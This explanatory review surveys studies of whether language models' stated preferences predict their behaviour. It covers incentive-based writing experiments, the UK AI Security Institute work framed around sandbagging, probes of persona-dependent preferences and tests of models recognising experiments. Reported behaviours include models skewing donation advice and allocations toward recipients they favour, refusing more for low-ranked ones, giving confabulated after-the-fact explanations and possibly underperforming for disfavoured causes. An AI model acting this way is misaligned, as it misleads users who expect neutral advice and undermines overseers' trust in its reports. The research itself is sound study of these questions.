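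Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities for each model in four groups of outcomes. Three groups involved saving a stated number of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species. The fourth consisted of political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices in pairs they had held back from the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and group.

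Within any one religion, nationality or species, the models almost always preferred saving more lives to saving fewer, which probably accounts for part of this accuracy. DeepSeek's three highest-ranked outcomes in the religion group each save 1,000 people, and its three lowest each save one. This preference can't explain the 92.1 per cent accuracy for policies, which have no numbers of lives to compare.

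Each model then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, postmortems (reports on what went wrong in an incident) and English translations of Chinese passages. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. In one example, the model had to write 250 to 400 words on whether cities should replace street parking with bike lanes, and winning would save 60 giant pandas.

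The model did each writing task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. The prompts were otherwise identical. Three other models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini) then judged which text was better, without seeing the outcome offered for each. They saw each pair in both orders, and the majority decided the result.

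Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 pairs. When the judges picked a winner, they chose the text written for the preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome.

That second result is weaker than it sounds because the judges declared a winner in only 3,865 pairs, an average of 138 per combination. After correction for 28 tests, a combination needed a win rate of roughly 64 per cent to count as positive, so the tests would usually have missed a modest effect. The overall interval is more informative, since even its upper end, 53.6 per cent, would mean only a small average effect. If ties count as half a win for each side, the overall win rate drops to about 50.6 per cent.

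Essays written for preferred outcomes were also only 0.3 words longer on average, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.7 words.

### What the controls rule out

A null result could also occur because the judges can't recognise better writing, the models already write as well as they can, or the models ignore anything a prompt says about sponsors. Zhou and Ackerman ran further comparisons to check these possibilities. The table shows how often the first-named side won, excluding ties.

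| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred against dispreferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |
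| Preferred outcome against standard prompt | 45.3% | 49.2% | 50.7% | 49.0% | 48.6% |

Both prompts in the effort comparison offered the same prize, healthcare at a children's hospital, but one added a plea to take the greatest possible care. The plea produced reliably better work in 25 of the 28 combinations. It made essays 17 words longer and postmortems 66 words longer on average, and a separate model that was not told which text had followed the plea rated the arguments in the plea essays as deeper. The judges could therefore detect improvement, and the models had room to improve.

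This success is partly due to how Zhou and Ackerman selected the tasks. They found that a strong exhortation had no effect on scores on tests of science, mathematics and coding, then chose these tasks because it did improve the work. That is reasonable for a control, which only has to confirm that the quality of the work can change, but it makes the 25 successes weak evidence of how models respond to exhortation in general.

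In the role comparison, the prompt ended by calling the model either a "world-class" or a "skilled" essayist, translator and so on. It did not mention effort, but the "world-class" version produced reliably better work in 10 of the 28 combinations, so a model's work can improve without an explicit order to try harder. However, "world-class" still indicates what standard to aim for, as the plea does, while a promise to save pandas does not. The two successful cues may have worked as instructions about the text, without increasing the model's motivation to win.

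The comparison with harmful outcomes tests whether models take any account of the prize. In these competitions, a win would fund something like research into biological weapons that target particular ethnic groups. Even after Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals, the remaining texts were worse than those from a competition with no stated prize, so the models evidently took the sponsor into account. These texts were also shorter, by about 15 words for essays and 20 for grant abstracts.

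The last row of the table compares preferred outcomes with the standard children's hospital prompt, to check whether models were already doing their best for both the preferred and the dispreferred outcome. Models had done much better with the plea for effort than with the standard prompt, so they had room to improve on it, but the preferred outcomes gave no improvement.

Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the prizes were too similar in value to produce an effect. The gap in fitted utility between the two outcomes ranged from 0.31 to 4.23, and each extra unit multiplied the preferred side's odds of winning by only 1.03 (interval 0.93 to 1.14). Letting the models reason before writing their essays produced no effect either.

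### Outcomes that make the work worse

The harmful outcomes also complicate the conclusion, because they changed the models' work even though good outcomes did not. The models would almost certainly have ranked the harmful outcomes last if Zhou and Ackerman had included them in the paired choices.

The main data show a hint of the same pattern. Zhou and Ackerman divided the pairs into ten groups by utility gap, and in the group with the largest gaps the preferred side won 57.3 per cent of the time. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the excess came entirely from policies, apparently because the models did worse work for policies they ranked low. For most of the models, the lowest-ranked policies included a nationwide abortion ban and wider use of the death penalty.

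Preferences may affect effort, but only when the model strongly disfavours the outcome. Alternatively, the reduced effort may come from training models to refuse harmful requests, since a model that doesn't refuse outright may still comply less fully. These outcomes can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same behaviour.

The other three groups give a cleaner test because their low-ranked outcomes save few lives but harm nobody. In those groups, a larger utility gap did not reliably improve results for the preferred side. Zhou and Ackerman stress that even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not produce better writing than a competition with nothing at stake.

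### Objections to the null result

One reader of the forum post asked whether training had already pushed the quality of the models' writing to its limit, so that preferences couldn't improve it. Ackerman replied that some prompts did improve it. The same reader suggested that base models might have a link between preferences and quality that further training breaks. Ackerman agreed that base models would be interesting to test but saw no reason to expect them to act on preferences more readily. The experiment can't settle this because none of the seven models was a base model.

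A second objection is that the models may not believe the offer, since no sponsor is likely to save 60 pandas because of an essay about bike lanes. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes did change the work, even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt. Ackerman also noted that when the models reasoned before writing, other models that read the reasoning found signs that they believed the offer much more often than signs that they suspected it was fictional.

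The first reply is less convincing than it seems. Assistants in stories often decline to help with harmful projects, so a model can react to biological weapons without believing that anyone will fund them. But the outcome for the pandas may work as an incentive only if the model believes it is real. The second reply is better evidence, though a model may also go along with a premise in its reasoning without believing it.

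One reader proposed a more natural setting, in which a student who wants a career in panda conservation needs help passing a class. Another commenter pointed out that this would replace the value of a panda with the value of one person's career. Ackerman added that a realistic prompt can easily reveal what the experimenter hopes to see, and that models will respond to such hints.

The prizes also went to other people, to animals or to a country's citizens, never to the model. A person may sincerely prefer that a charity save 1,000 strangers rather than one, yet write the same essay in either case, perhaps because they want to win anyway. Zhou and Ackerman did not run the experiment on people, so their results don't show that models differ from people in this respect. Another reader suggested doing so, but Ackerman said it was beyond the project's scope and budget.

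### Offers of money

Money is at least nominally a reward for the model itself, but neither the promise of $1,000 in the motivation study nor the smaller bonus that Belotti and colleagues offered improved the models' work.

Belotti and colleagues' null result is harder to interpret than Zhou and Ackerman's because many of their eight tasks left little room for a bonus to help. Without any mention of money, the models got 100 per cent of the additions right and between 90 and 98 per cent of the answers in three other tasks. But they solved only 25 per cent of the sudokus and counted the zeros in a grid correctly only 27 per cent of the time. The models saw the tasks as images, and a model that can't read a grid reliably may not improve by trying harder. Accuracy was well away from both extremes in only one task, reading distorted text, where it was 77 per cent.

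Belotti and colleagues also had no equivalent of the plea for effort, so they can't show that any change in the prompt would have raised these scores. Their sample is large, with 3,680 answers in each condition, and the estimated effects are all close to zero. Several p-values in their tables are above 1, which is impossible, but the estimates and standard errors support the same conclusion. The experiment shows that a verbal bonus does not help with these tasks, but it is much weaker evidence that models cannot respond to incentives.

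Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, that neither tips nor threats meaningfully affected overall performance on difficult academic tests. Accuracy changed a lot on some individual questions, but there was no reliable way to predict which ones. Someone who tried a tip on a few questions could therefore easily conclude that tips work.

### Advice, refusals and correct answers

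Slama, Souly and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, studied a wider range of behaviour in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They were interested in sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model could sandbag to serve its own aims only if those aims influenced its work. According to the institute's summary, the experiments test this precondition, not sandbagging itself.

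Slama and colleagues tested five unnamed models from two companies. Each model chose one recipient from every possible pair of 72 potential donation recipients, 2,556 pairs in all. In a separate test, it ranked 36 of them in a single answer. The two rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

The models then answered questions from simulated users. The table shows how each kind of behaviour correlated with the models' preferences. A positive correlation means that a model favoured the recipients it preferred.

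| Behaviour | Rank correlation with preference | Models showing the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Saying which of two recipients a user should donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 | All five |
| Dividing a hypothetical $100,000 among 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 | All five |
| Giving donation advice without refusing | 0.57 to 0.83 | All five |
| Answering reading questions correctly | −0.24 to 0.64 | Two |

The first correlation is so high partly because asking which recipient a model prefers is close to asking which one a user should support. The advice prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which Slama and colleagues say may have permitted the models to use their own preferences. The result still matters to users who want neutral advice, but it shows only that one choice predicts another.

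The refusals are less directly relevant to the original question. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get a recommendation, and all five models refused more often when the pair included recipients they ranked low. Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing. When the recipients were among the most preferred, at least 96 per cent of these models' refusals described the choice as personal. For the least preferred, 51 to 61 per cent did, and more refusals cited a duty to stay neutral.

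Slama and colleagues tested performance with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They told each model that the user was in a competition and would donate any winnings to a named recipient. Two of the five models answered more accurately when they preferred the recipient. A third tended to do the opposite, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two sets of questions. The other two showed no reliable pattern.

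The strongest correlation, 0.64, corresponds to a very small effect. That model's accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the recipients it liked least to 89.5 per cent for those it liked most, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation can still be high because it measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, and with thousands of questions per recipient even a tiny difference can show up consistently. By the standard Slama and colleagues set before the experiment, an effect in two of five models is weak evidence.

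The models' refusals give some reason to think these small effects are real. The model with the strongest correlation also refused BoolQ questions more often when the money would go to a recipient it ranked low. The model with the opposite tendency in accuracy refused more often for recipients it ranked high. If the second pattern is real, that model's ranking is connected to its work, but in the opposite direction from what a desire for the outcome would predict.

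On longer tasks, having a preferred recipient made no detectable difference to performance. Slama and colleagues used 53 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench. They compared only each model's five most and five least preferred recipients, and ran each task five times per recipient. That gives each group 1,325 attempts on GAIA and 400 on Cybench, too few to reveal a difference of less than one percentage point like the one on BoolQ. Slama and colleagues therefore advise caution about these null results.

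Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between advice and performance. Training for helpfulness may outweigh a model's preferences whenever a user needs a correct answer. If so, preferences might have more influence in ambiguous situations or in models with weaker training. Alternatively, the rankings may be associations that models learned from text, consistent enough to answer a question but connected to little else. Zhou and Ackerman's results fit both explanations.

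### Why motivation ratings still predict performance

These results seem to conflict with *Motivation in Large Language Models*, in which higher task ratings correlated with better work. A reader of Ackerman's post cited that study as evidence that preferences drive behaviour. Ackerman replied that his experiment kept the task the same and changed only the outcome, whereas a model's rating of a task may be a prediction of how well it will do that task.

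The correlation in the motivation study is across different tasks, so it can't show whether a model would write a better story if it were more motivated to succeed. Zhou and Ackerman tried to test this by changing the prize.

The motivation study's own analysis supports Ackerman's point about prediction. It found two factors underlying the ratings, "want" (interest, challenge and value) and "able" (a sense of mastery and a lack of fear). Overall motivation correlated at 0.90 with "want" and 0.80 with "able", so the ratings reflect expected ability as well as interest.

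The two studies' results also agree where their methods overlap. The motivation study's promises and threats left the task unchanged, and they did not improve average performance either.

### Choosing an outcome and working for it

People who prefer an outcome usually choose it when someone offers it and work harder when work would bring it about. The experiments with models repeatedly find such choices but rarely, if at all, find the extra effort. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices should not count as evidence that a preference has incentive value. Their results support this for the models and tasks they tested, but they did not test the most advanced models available, and they accept that results might differ in other settings.

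Ackerman also writes that apparently misaligned preferences of this kind are probably not a safety concern. That doesn't follow, because some tasks consist of making choices. A model that divides $100,000 among charities can favour the ones it prefers without working any harder, and all five models that Slama and colleagues tested did so. A model that ranked some nationalities above others could do harm with ordinary effort if its task was to allocate medical aid.

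A model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict its choices, even when the task consists only of making choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard one-off preference questions with their decisions in strategic games. The answers implied more concern for a partner's payoff than the decisions did. They also implied that every model cared a great deal about the environment, while the decisions implied substantially less concern.

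The null results also don't rule out preferences between tasks. A model may still prefer a shorter list when the work is tedious, for example, since that preference determines which job it takes and need not affect how well it does the job. Neither Zhou and Ackerman nor Slama and colleagues let a model decide how much work to take on for a better outcome.

An experimenter could combine the two designs by letting a model choose between sorting 20 items to save one panda and sorting 100 items to save 60, then requiring it to do the work it chose. The model might reliably choose the 100 items, but choose the 20 when both jobs would save only one panda. It might still sort the 100 items no more accurately than it would for no reward. Such a model would have a trade-off preference but show no incentive effect.

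## Whose preferences the answers express

The models in these experiments gain nothing from a reward and never tire, so it isn't obvious why their choices between effort and reward should be consistent. One explanation is that a model predicts what people would choose, since its training text includes many examples of people weighing work against pay. Another is that it plays a character, either the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be or someone the prompt describes. A third is that the model has a disposition of its own, which affects its choices whatever character it plays.

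These explanations can overlap, since a trained assistant may get its attitude to dull work from human writing, but experiments could tell them apart. The invented model's indifference point for the 100-item job is 18 points. An experimenter could ask the model which job most people would take. If its own choices are predictions about people, these answers should give the same indifference point, for this job and for others. The experimenter could also have the model play a lazy character and a keen one. If the choices express the character's preferences, the indifference point should move, perhaps to 30 points for the lazy character and 12 for the keen one.

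Such a shift would not rule out an underlying disposition, because a model that has one could still act lazy on request. To test for one, an experimenter could have two models play the same ten characters. If one model's indifference point were about 4 points higher than the other's for every character, the difference would come from the models rather than the characters.

### Predicting which life Americans prefer

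*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely a model's choices match people's. The researchers showed pairs of life stories to Americans and to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each of the 28 basic stories described a person's family, work, hobbies and death. The researchers varied some details at random, including age at death (60 to 90) and household income (up to a third above or below a typical figure for the occupation). In a quarter of the questions, one story also mentioned hardship at work, such as stress or irregular hours.

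The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4 answered the same questions, once with a single letter and once after reasoning. Its prompt began with the statement that it was an adult American. Abdel Haq and colleagues report agreement as correlations, which the table converts to percentages.

| Measure | Another person | GPT-5.4, direct answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
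|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a random person's choice | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Same choice when the question is repeated | 74% | 92% | 94% |
| Value of avoiding hardship at work, compared with people's | – | 32% lower | 75% higher |
| Value of a longer life, compared with people's | – | 44% higher | 126% higher |

GPT-5.4's choice therefore predicts a random American's choice better than another American's choice does. This is possible because people are inconsistent and disagree with each other. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer at random about 30 per cent of the time, and that in an average pair 80 per cent truly prefer one story and 20 per cent the other. Someone who always chose the majority's favourite would match a random person's answer about 71 per cent of the time, so GPT-5.4 is close to the maximum.

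They also estimate that GPT-5.4 correctly inferred the majority's preference in 86 per cent of pairs when it answered directly and 92 per cent after reasoning, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points. Their statistical model treats a failed inference as a random guess, which matches the majority's preference half the time. Leaving aside random noise in its answers, GPT-5.4 would therefore side with the majority in about 93 per cent of pairs when answering directly and 96 per cent after reasoning. It can't have copied these answers from published results, because the researchers collected its answers before releasing the survey.

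### The price of hardship

The sentences about hardship are the closest this study comes to effort. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated the value of avoiding hardship by dividing hardship's effect on choices by income's effect. They report GPT-5.4's value only relative to the human value. For example, if people would give up 10 per cent of their income to avoid some hardship, GPT-5.4's answers would imply giving up about 7 per cent when it answers directly and about 17 per cent when it reasons first.

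Neither figure differs significantly from the human value, though the estimates are imprecise. But GPT-5.4's two values differ by a factor of about 2.6, which the standard errors for its own choices can't easily explain. Reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly better at predicting which life a person would choose, but moved its exchange rates further from the human ones. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the model focus on a story's most striking features, while trade-offs between amounts may depend more on intuition.

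Smaller and older OpenAI models also predicted people's choices better than another person's choice did, but their values for avoiding hardship ranged from 45 per cent below the human value to 76 per cent above it. A model can therefore predict people's choices well and still give a poor estimate of the exchange rate those choices imply.

### Why a good prediction says little about the model

The researchers told GPT-5.4 to answer as an American and judged it by its agreement with Americans. The better it does on this test, the less reason there is to explain its answers by a preference of its own. The model has no household income and will not die at 73. A model that cared nothing about hardship could match people as closely as one that disliked it, if both had learned what people choose.

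Success on the test doesn't show that GPT-5.4 lacks preferences either. A model that had acquired human tastes from human writing would also agree with people. The test can't distinguish having those tastes from predicting them, and neither can GPT-5.4's high consistency, because a model that predicts them well would also answer consistently.

The same problem affects experiments that never mention people. A person with 160 temperatures to convert might well prefer a list of 80, so a model that takes the shorter list could be predicting a human choice. Cases where the model's choices differ from people's are the most informative. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. This effect is hard to explain as a prediction of human behaviour, but it is a position bias, unrelated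 to hardship or income.

GPT-5.4 was also much better at predicting a typical American than at adapting to a particular one. Abdel Haq and colleagues repeated the test after telling the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. Another version added the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes, including willingness to work extra for more pay. This information changed many of GPT-5.4's choices, but its agreement with the respondents stayed between 66 and 68 per cent.

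### Models' explanations of their own answers

Another approach is to ask the model where its answer came from. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents in the first choice to 13 cents in the last. Each model had to name the first choice in which it would wait.

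Alibaba's Qwen3 named question 5, where the earlier payment is 16 cents. When the researchers asked how it knew, it replied that it had "simulated a plausible human-like decision pattern". On another run it named question 4 and attributed the change to sampling from a range of typical human responses. DeepSeek's model and Google's Gemini gave similar explanations.

These replies support the idea that the models were predicting people, but they are self-reports written after the answer, and they may not describe what produced it. DeepSeek's model first wrote that it switched at question 7 because it would prefer to wait for the larger sum. It wrote that it had no preferences, and described a calculation, only after the researchers asked how it knew. It wrote that it had used a common threshold of about 30 per cent for the increase from 14 to 20 cents, but that increase is 43 per cent. The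 error suggests that the model made up the calculation afterwards. Developers may also train assistants to deny having personal preferences, so a model might give this kind of reply whatever had determined its choice.

Unlike Qwen3, which described its answer as a simulation, GPT-5.4 described its answers as preferences. In the four summaries of its reasoning that Abdel Haq and colleagues published, GPT-5.4 compares the good and bad parts of each life and decides which one it favours. None of the summaries mentions predicting what an American would choose, although GPT-5.4's choices did predict Americans' choices well. The wording of a model's explanation therefore can't establish whether a choice expresses the model's own preference or simulates someone else's.

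Mazyaki and colleagues also varied the character, telling models to act as a human, an AI agent or a finance minister, or to imagine living through a national disaster. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok 3 mini, favoured later payments when acting as a finance minister or an AI, and earlier ones when imagining a disaster. This fits the character explanation better than the idea that models make a single prediction about people, though a model could also be predicting what a finance minister or an AI would say. Telling the models that they lived in Iran, the United States or Europe made little difference.

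### Reading preferences from internal activity

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences inside two open models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B. A persona is a character that a model plays, including its default assistant. The researchers had the model choose which of two tasks to complete, drawing the pairs from a set of 6,000 that included real user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. From these choices, they fitted a utility to each task.

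They then gave the model one task at a time and recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers, at the end of the prompt. Using 4,000 of the tasks, they looked for a weighted sum of these numbers that matched the fitted utilities:

û = w · x + b

Here x is the internal activity, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and û is the predicted utility. Researchers call this method a linear probe. On tasks left out of the fitting, the predicted utilities correlated with those from each model's choices at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left out a whole topic and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

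A probe could predict the utilities by detecting what a task is about, without detecting any preference. Gilg and colleagues therefore fitted another probe to the output of a model designed to represent the content of text. That probe predicted the utilities less accurately, so a task's subject does not seem to explain the whole result.

They also tested whether the weights could change Gemma's choices. When they added the pattern given by w to the activity for one task and subtracted it from the activity for the other, Gemma chose the first task about 99 per cent of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1 per cent of the time. A random pattern of the same strength had no effect.

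Two other results limit what this shows. In a small pilot with Qwen, adding the pattern barely changed its choices, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. Removing the pattern from Gemma's activity left at least 98 per cent of its choices unchanged. Gemma can therefore make nearly all of its choices without the pattern, even though the pattern can control them.

### What carried over between characters

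Gilg and colleagues then had Gemma play six other characters, each described in a paragraph. One was a "slacker" who would rather do ten easy tasks than one hard one. Others included a mathematician, a contrarian and a cruel character who enjoyed causing harm. The characters' preferences differed widely. No two sets of utilities correlated above 0.51, and the cruel character's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's.

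The researchers had fitted the probe to the assistant, and they then applied it to Gemma's activity when it played the other characters. The probe's predictions correlated with the cruel character's utilities at 0.24. If the probe detected only what the assistant would like, the correlation should have been about −0.15. The probe also predicted every other character's utilities better than the assistant's own utilities did. Gemma therefore seems to reuse some of the same internal patterns to represent what its current character favours, though a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the cruel character's utilities.

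The slacker is the most relevant character for studies of effort. Of all the probes, the one fitted to the slacker was the best at predicting its own character's choices and the worst at predicting other characters' choices. Aversion to effort may therefore rely less on shared patterns than other preferences do, though one character is weak evidence for that.

Two characters can share an internal pattern without sharing a preference, just as two cooks can weigh different ingredients on the same kitchen scales, which have no preference of their own. The third explanation holds only if some preference persists when the character changes.

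Gilg and colleagues looked for signs that one agent with the assistant's tastes underlies every character. If it did, a probe fitted to one character and applied to another should make errors that lean toward the assistant's utilities. The errors leaned mainly toward the character used to fit the probe. After the researchers accounted for that, the predictions most resembled the mathematician character's utilities, followed closely by the assistant's. The researchers conclude that there is no clear preference toward which all the characters lean.

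This test could have missed a disposition unlike any of the seven characters. Most characters' utilities were weakly and positively correlated, which might reflect a small shared disposition or just that some tasks appeal to almost anyone. The descriptions also list what each character likes, so it is unsurprising that Gemma's choices changed. A better test for effort would use characters with no stated attitude to work, such as a nurse or an accountant, and check whether they all showed the same aversion to long jobs.

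Results also differed when training, rather than a prompt, created the character. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist and found that probes barely carried over between the sadist and the assistant, with correlations of −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. But in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the assistant's probe carried over to some extent to all 11 trained characters they tested. They suggest that smaller models may represent different characters' preferences with the same patterns, while larger models keep them more separate. The two experiments also used different characters and training data, so model size may not explain the difference.

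### Whether models recognise the test

A model that recognises a psychological experiment may give the answer it associates with that experiment. In the study by Mazyaki and colleagues, DeepSeek's model and Gemini both described the questions about 20 cents as a classic experiment. DeepSeek's model named an economist who studies impatience and wrote that it had aimed for an answer within the normal human range. But it wrote this only after the researchers asked for an explanation, so it may not have recognised the experiment when it chose.

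Whether a model recognises a test probably depends on the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes called a choice between two harmful tasks a test, while the reasoning of Zhou and Ackerman's models mostly suggested that they believed the prizes were real. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model that recognises a question from a published experiment could give the textbook human answer or the answer it predicts its developer would prefer. An experimenter could check for this by disguising the question while keeping the same trade-off. If the indifference point moved, the original answer may have depended on the model recognising the experiment.

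Requiring the model to do the chosen work makes the question more like ordinary use, but only partly solves the problem. Users rarely offer a model two unrelated jobs and ask which it prefers, so the model may still recognize the format as an experiment. It can also still predict a human choice or play a character, such as a slacker who picks the shorter list and then completes it.

A less obvious test would hide the choice in normal work. A simulated user could send ten jobs of different lengths and say that any six will do for today. The experimenter would vary how useful each job was to the user and record which ones the model completed. Those choices would show how the model weighs length against usefulness, without anyone asking it about its preferences.

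### Two readings of "preference"

A sceptic could argue that a consistent answer shows only that the model is good at continuing text about choices. An actor who plays a miser may refuse to pay for dinner every night on stage, but we can't infer from this how the actor spends money. GPT-5.4 can make human-like choices between lives it will never lead, and one paragraph of instructions can make Gemma avoid effort. A sceptic would therefore attribute an indifference point to the people or character the model imitates.

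On a dispositional reading, a preference is a reliable tendency to choose one thing over another. Gilg and colleagues use the word in roughly this sense when they say that models can have preferences because they reliably pick some tasks over others. A tendency that began as imitation still counts as a preference on this reading, since people also learn many of their tastes from others. If an assistant takes the shorter list whenever the user leaves the choice open, the user gets less work done regardless of where the tendency came from.

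This definition is useful only if the tendency concerns the work and the reward, not the order or wording of the options, and if the claim names the character and the conditions. For example, GPT-5.4's exchange rate between hardship and income applies to GPT-5.4 answering as an adult American, and it changes when the model reasons before answering.

The dispositional reading is enough to predict how an assistant will behave, as long as the experiment uses the same character that users will meet. It helps less in deciding whether the model itself has interests that others should respect. Gilg and colleagues argue that being able to fare well or badly in a way that matters morally seems to require broadly consistent preferences, so characters may be better candidates for it than models. They add that their experiments do not test whether models are conscious or have welfare. If a dislike of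 long work disappears when one paragraph of the prompt changes, it is better evidence about the character than about the model playing it.
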